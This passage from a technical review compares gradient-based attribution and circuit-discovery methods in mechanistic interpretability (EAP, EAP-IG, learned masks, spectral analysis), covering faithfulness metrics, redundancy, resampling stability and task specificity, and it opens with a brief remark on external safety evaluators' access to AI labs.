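Even less is known about OpenAI's plans. A CNBC report from October, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), quotes the company as "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors. It describes the level of access for evaluators in general as an open question. METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its access in its own report, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

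## Whether the scores show what the network relies on

People use attribution scores to predict the effect of changing one component alone, to divide the effect of changing many components at once among those components, and to decide which components belong in a circuit that suffices for the behaviour. A score that is accurate for one of these purposes can mislead someone who uses it for another. The correct scores for these purposes differ most when components can replace each other.

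### Two components that can replace each other

Let M = min(a₁ + a₂, 1), with both activations equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Setting either activation to zero leaves M at 1, because the other is still 1, but setting both to zero lowers M to 0.

The activations sum to 2, where M is flat, so the gradient gives each component a score of 0. The average slope on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 0.5, so path integration gives each component 0.5.

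The score of 0 correctly predicts the effect of removing either component alone, but this is partly luck, because a saturated component that matters on its own also gets 0. The score of 0.5 is a fair share of the joint effect, and the two shares add up to the whole change. Neither score shows which component belongs in a circuit, because either a₁ or a₂ is sufficient on its own.

Adding a third component shows how this affects a ranking. Let M = min(a₁ + a₂, 1) + 0.2a₃, with all three activations equal to 1, so M = 1.2. The table gives the share of M that a circuit keeps when we add components in order of their scores and set the rest to zero.

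| Ranking | Order | One component | Two components | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation (0, 0, 0.2) | a₃, a₁, a₂ | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| Path integration (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | a₁, a₂, a₃ | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Best possible | a₁, a₃, a₂ | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

The best order separates a₁ from a₂, although they have identical roles, because a₂ adds nothing once a₁ is in the circuit. Whether a component belongs in a circuit therefore depends on what the circuit already contains. A method that always gives identical components equal scores can find the best order only through lucky tie-breaking.

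### Two summaries of faithfulness

Circuit tests address the question of sufficiency. To compare methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark without picking one circuit size, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, measure faithfulness for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges. As before, a faithfulness f of 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the whole network. M is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the corrupted input. They plot f against circuit size and compute two numbers:

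- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose we measure f at circuit sizes of 0%, 50% and 100%. Method A gives 0, 1.4 and 1, while method B gives 0, 1 and 1. With the trapezoidal rule, A has a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.45, and B has 0.75 and 0.25. A does better on CPR, where higher is better, because its half-sized circuit gives the correct answer a larger advantage than the whole network does. B does better on CMD, where lower is better, because its half-sized circuit matches the network. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding the components that make the model do well, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task, including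 undesirable behaviour.

Edin and colleagues object that CMD worsens when a method correctly finds components with a strong negative effect, because the method puts them into small circuits, which lowers f. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to list influential components. But a small circuit that contains the negative components without the ones they counteract does not reproduce the network's behaviour, so a poor faithfulness score is also correct.

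### How gradient methods rank

The table shows some of Mueller and colleagues' CMD results. The multiple-choice questions are about the colours of objects, and the science questions are at school level. All methods except the random one used activations from corrupted inputs to compute their scores or masks.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | Easy science, Llama-3.1-8B |
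|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| EAP with a separate path for each layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
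| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average on both measures, but its lead over EAP on CMD is small. Averaged over all 11 combinations of model and task, EAP-IG scores 0.07 and EAP 0.08. The difference comes from IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and EAP is slightly ahead on the other ten combinations. Path averaging mattered more for circuits made of whole components, including on arithmetic. These circuits did worse than edge circuits of the same measured size, probably because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges.

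Exact patching of each edge was the best method in GPT-2 small but far worse than EAP in Qwen. The researchers also trained a small model to contain a known IOI circuit. For each method, they computed the probability that a random edge from this circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. EAP reached 0.73 and exact patching 0.28, which is worse than chance. They suggest that exact patching did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples and because it tests every edge alone. Testing edges alone would be a problem in our example with a₁ and a₂, where the exact effect of each is zero. But EAP also estimates the effects of single edges, so the number of examples may matter more. UGS, which learns to keep or replace many edges together, was not the best method either.

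*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry in the benchmark's 2025 competition that improved its results by merging three EAP-type scores with edge pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. The paper reports that the entry had the best overall CPR and CMD on the leaderboard at the time.

### Learning the ranking directly

A learned mask gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 that says how much of its own activation to keep, and training adjusts the weights to preserve the behaviour. Most such methods also penalise the number of components kept, and have to train a new mask for each circuit size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn one ranking for all sizes:

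1. Give every component a score of zero.
2. Draw a random budget k, the total amount of the network to keep.
3. Add the same constant to every score and apply a sigmoid, which turns each result into a weight between 0 and 1. Choose the constant so that the weights add up to k.
4. Run the network with each component's output set to its weight times the value it computes in this run, plus the remaining fraction times its corrupted activation.
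5. Do a backward pass from the output score, adjust the component scores to increase it, and return to step 2.

For example, if the scores are 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each weight grows with the budget, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones.

In the method's first step, all weights are equal, so every component is the same fraction of the way from its corrupted to its clean state. Averaged over budgets, the first update to each component's weight is proportional to its integrated gradients score minus the average score over components, with extra weight on the middle of the path. In later steps the weights differ, so the gradient at one component depends on which others the circuit would keep. This moves the method from dividing a joint effect towards choosing a circuit. It still would not choose between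 a₁ and a₂, because keeping half of each gives the full output, and so does keeping either one whole.

On the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, the edge version had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits therefore favoured the correct answer 5.6 times as strongly as the whole network did. The method found components that support the answer and left out those that oppose it. This is impressive as optimisation, but such circuits do not show how the whole network arrives at its much weaker preference.

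Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Logit differences have no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at one circuit size can make up for failure at another. Large circuits also dominate the area, because circuits with 50% to 100% of the components make up half of it. A random ranking gets about 0.25 merely because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 in that range. They therefore propose compactness, which measures how often the circuit prefers the correct answer and spaces circuit sizes logarithmically. By this measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component, so integrated gradients is much more competitive at finding small circuits than the leaderboard suggests.

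Two older mask methods, when trained for a single size, had lower compactness than gradient times activation. Training them for many sizes helped, but they still did worse than the new method and took about 50 times as much computation. The comparison also showed that the weaker gradient methods go wrong on MLP blocks. They ranked attention heads much as the new method did but ranked MLP blocks differently, while exact patching and the stronger gradient methods matched its rankings of both.

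### Heroes, bloats and redundancy

Ye (2026) reports a much more negative result in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven integers, then tested them on sequences of eight to eleven. Each network had four layers, each with four heads and one MLP, making 20 components in total. Ye ranked the components once by the size of a gradient and once by the accuracy lost when an average replaced the component's output.

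The rank correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 over nine networks trained on reversal, but only 0.27 over ten trained on sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Ye calls a component a Hidden Hero if the gradient ranks it at least six places too low, and a Gradient Bloat if the gradient ranks it at least six places too high. In the sorting networks, the second layer contained 21 of the 35 Bloat heads, and the last layer contained 17 of the 31 Hero heads and no Bloats.

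Removing the Bloat heads one at a time from the sorting networks lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Even independent effects would add up, so the joint drop should be compared with the sum of the individual drops. There were an average of 3.5 Bloat heads per network, so if the joint removals covered all of them, that sum is about 11 points. The joint drop is then roughly four times the sum, which is good evidence of redundancy. Ye describes the joint drop as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure is the ratio of the joint drop to the average single drop.

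A high gradient score for a redundant component is also not always an error, because the network may rely on the group the component belongs to. On reversal, removing the two most extreme Heroes lowered accuracy by 36.4 points and removing two Bloats lowered it by 10.1, so the gradient did rank the wrong components highly. On sorting, removing two Bloats lowered accuracy by 25.4 points and removing two Heroes lowered it by 13.9, although the results varied widely between networks. The gradient scores of the sorting Bloats overstated their individual importance but correctly reflected the network's reliance on them as a group.

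Ye proposes that redundant components all receive large gradients because each of them is active. But in our example, redundancy makes the gradients zero. Depth may explain more of the pattern. The average gradient in the sorting networks fell from 0.172 in the second layer to 0.052 in the last, so a ranking across layers favours heads in early layers regardless of what they do. Normalising the scores within each layer, as Molchanov and colleagues did for image networks, might have helped, but Ye did not report doing this.

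The result also provides little evidence about attribution patching. Ye's score is the size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, divided by the square root of the number of weights. It does not multiply the gradient by an activation or by a change in activation, and it leaves out the query and key weights. Ye cites Michel and colleagues as an example of pruning by gradient size, but their score includes the activation. Ye also acknowledges that it is unknown whether the failure on sorting carries over to large pretrained models.

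### Do other prompts give the same circuit?

A circuit is hard to interpret if a slightly different set of prompts would have produced a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether this happens with EAP and its variants on three tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They then found a circuit for each dataset.

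They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an index of 72/128 = 0.56, close to the average of 0.561 over all models and tasks. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.799.

Part of the variation is in the effects themselves. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly and found that an edge's effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. But many edges may have scores near the cut-off for the circuit, in which case small errors change which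 edges are included. Méloux and colleagues also note that their index counts all edges equally, so the circuit could have a stable core even if its other edges change.

Changing the settings had even larger effects. The table shows circuits for the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's, and the last column compares each circuit with the most typical one.

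| Gradient method | Scores combined by | Replacement | Edges | Error | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Sum | Average | 28 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Corrupted | 16 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted | 23 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| EAP-IG with paths between activations | Sum | Corrupted | 17 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG | Median | Corrupted | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Circuits with almost no edges in common did equally well here. Their differences in size exaggerate the disagreement, since the index for a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 can be at most 10/28 = 0.36. The error also varied suspiciously little. On IOI, it was 0.69 in five of the seven settings, whether the circuit had 3 edges or 12. Perhaps none of these tiny circuits did much, in which case their disagreement is weak evidence about the method. Comparing their error with that of an empty circuit would help to settle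 this.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much a circuit changes under resampling, and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also distinguish instability, which more data might reduce, from the possibility that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. In our first example, the circuits {a₁} and {a₂} have a Jaccard index of 0 but both suffice, so no amount of data would show that only one is right.

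Some of the variation may also come from the model using different computations for different prompts. Sun scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in how many digits each number had. The problems fell into about five groups based on the rank correlations between their scores. In one group the first number was longer, and in another the second was. Swapping the two numbers changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. A circuit found on a dataset that mixes these problems would depend on the mixture, even if every score were exact.

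### Do other tasks give the same circuit?

Even a stable circuit may not be specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested stability and specificity for six tasks in five models, with 1,000 examples per task. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

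Consistency was the share of each example's selection that belonged to the task's circuit. Specificity was the number of accuracy points a task lost when its own circuit was set to zero, minus its average loss when the circuit of one of the other five tasks was removed instead. If a task loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 55 without another task's circuit, its specificity is 5.

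| Units and method | Median consistency (%) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLPs, removing the circuit for addition hurt a model's performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions did. For most tasks, removing one of these circuits did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and type, but the circuits mostly contained components that many tasks need. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred between examples of the same task. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved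 much like neurons.

The test may understate how task-specific the scores for heads and MLPs are. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching in an activation from a closely matched prompt, whereas setting an MLP to zero also removes everything it does for language in general. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced activations with averages, but averages also remove information that a matched prompt would keep. A component can therefore carry information specific to addition and still be necessary for every other task. The result still matters to anyone who wants to edit or disable a single ability, because removing a whole component also harms other abilities.

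The choice of method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores was only 0.36. If both methods measured what the network relies on, in the same sense of "relies on", their scores should agree much more closely.

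### Looking for what paraphrases share

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to make circuits more consistent by using only what the gradients of many prompts have in common. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, needs no corrupted inputs. It takes 100 prompts for a task, each in five paraphrases, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. It then proceeds in four steps:

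1. Average the gradients over the paraphrases of each prompt.
2. For the attention heads of one layer, stack the 100 averages into a matrix and apply a singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular directions in weight space, ordered by how much of the gradients' squared length they account for.
3. Keep the first directions that together account for at least 95%, and compute how much of them lies in each head's weights, per weight.
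4. Multiply the result by the layer's consistency, which is the length of the average gradient after rescaling each prompt's gradient to length 1.

The method does the same for the MLPs. In an example with two heads of one weight each, the heads' gradients are (3, 0.5) on one prompt and (3, −0.5) on another. The first direction, (1, 0), accounts for 97% of the squared length, so the method drops the second direction. The consistency is 0.99, so the first head scores 0.99 and the second scores 0. The method treats the second head's gradient as noise because it changed sign between prompts. But if the gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the first direction accounts for only 90%, so the method keeps both directions and gives the heads equal scores, although the first head's gradient is still three times as large as the second's. The scores also have no sign, so they do not show whether a head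 helps or hinders the behaviour.

To test the rankings, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations of the highest-scoring heads in GPT-2 small with corrupted ones and measured how quickly the behaviour disappeared. On the six tasks in their main comparison, their method was about as good as EAP and EAP-IG or slightly better. On IOI, its top ten heads all belonged to the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand. A ranking by gradient size alone was hardly better than a random one. This agrees with Ye's result on sorting and suggests that Ye's conclusion applies to gradient size, not to the whole family of methods.

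This is good evidence that paraphrases can replace matched pairs for finding important heads. The comparison measured how much the selected heads mattered, not whether new prompts would select the same ones, so it is not direct evidence of greater stability. The researchers also found nine units, almost all in the first three layers, that supported all twelve tasks. Heads that served one task or a few related ones were mostly in the later layers. Circuits may therefore overlap less when compared only on their late heads, although Li and Subramani's results show that whole MLPs would still be shared.

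### Screening, then intervening

Defenders of gradient methods can reply that researchers do not have to trust the scores, because they can confirm the highest ones by patching, as Nanda recommends. Errors then waste some computation but do not lead to false claims. Ye recommends much the same practice in calling for causal validation.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 components matter, and the 50 highest scores include 15 of them. Patching those 50 shows that 15 matter and 35 don't, but it doesn't reveal that five important components are missing. Patching another 50 chosen at random from the remaining 950 would have only a 24% chance of including any of the five. The sampling method of Kramár and colleagues can put an upper bound on the size of a missed effect, if the effects of different components are roughly additive.

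When components are redundant, patching them one at a time can wrongly rule out components the network relies on. Path integration gives a₁ and a₂ a score of 0.5 each, but patching either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests them individually would reject both. Most of Ye's sorting Bloats would fail the same check, with an average drop of 3.1 points, although accuracy collapses when they are all removed. The highest-scoring components therefore need testing in groups as well as individually.

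Testing a whole circuit catches more omissions, because everything outside the circuit is replaced at once. It also needs a counterpart that removes the circuit and leaves the rest of the network intact. For M = min(a₁ + a₂, 1), the two tests give:

| Circuit | M with only the circuit kept | M with only the circuit removed |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 |
| a₁ and a₂ | 1 | 0 |

Both circuits suffice for the output, but only the second contains everything that can produce it. A researcher would choose the first for a minimal explanation but needs the second to disable the behaviour. Neither test shows that the circuit is specific to the task or that other prompts would give the same one. Checking this requires measuring how much removing the circuit damages other tasks and repeating the search on resampled prompts, which takes many more runs than confirming the highest-scoring components.
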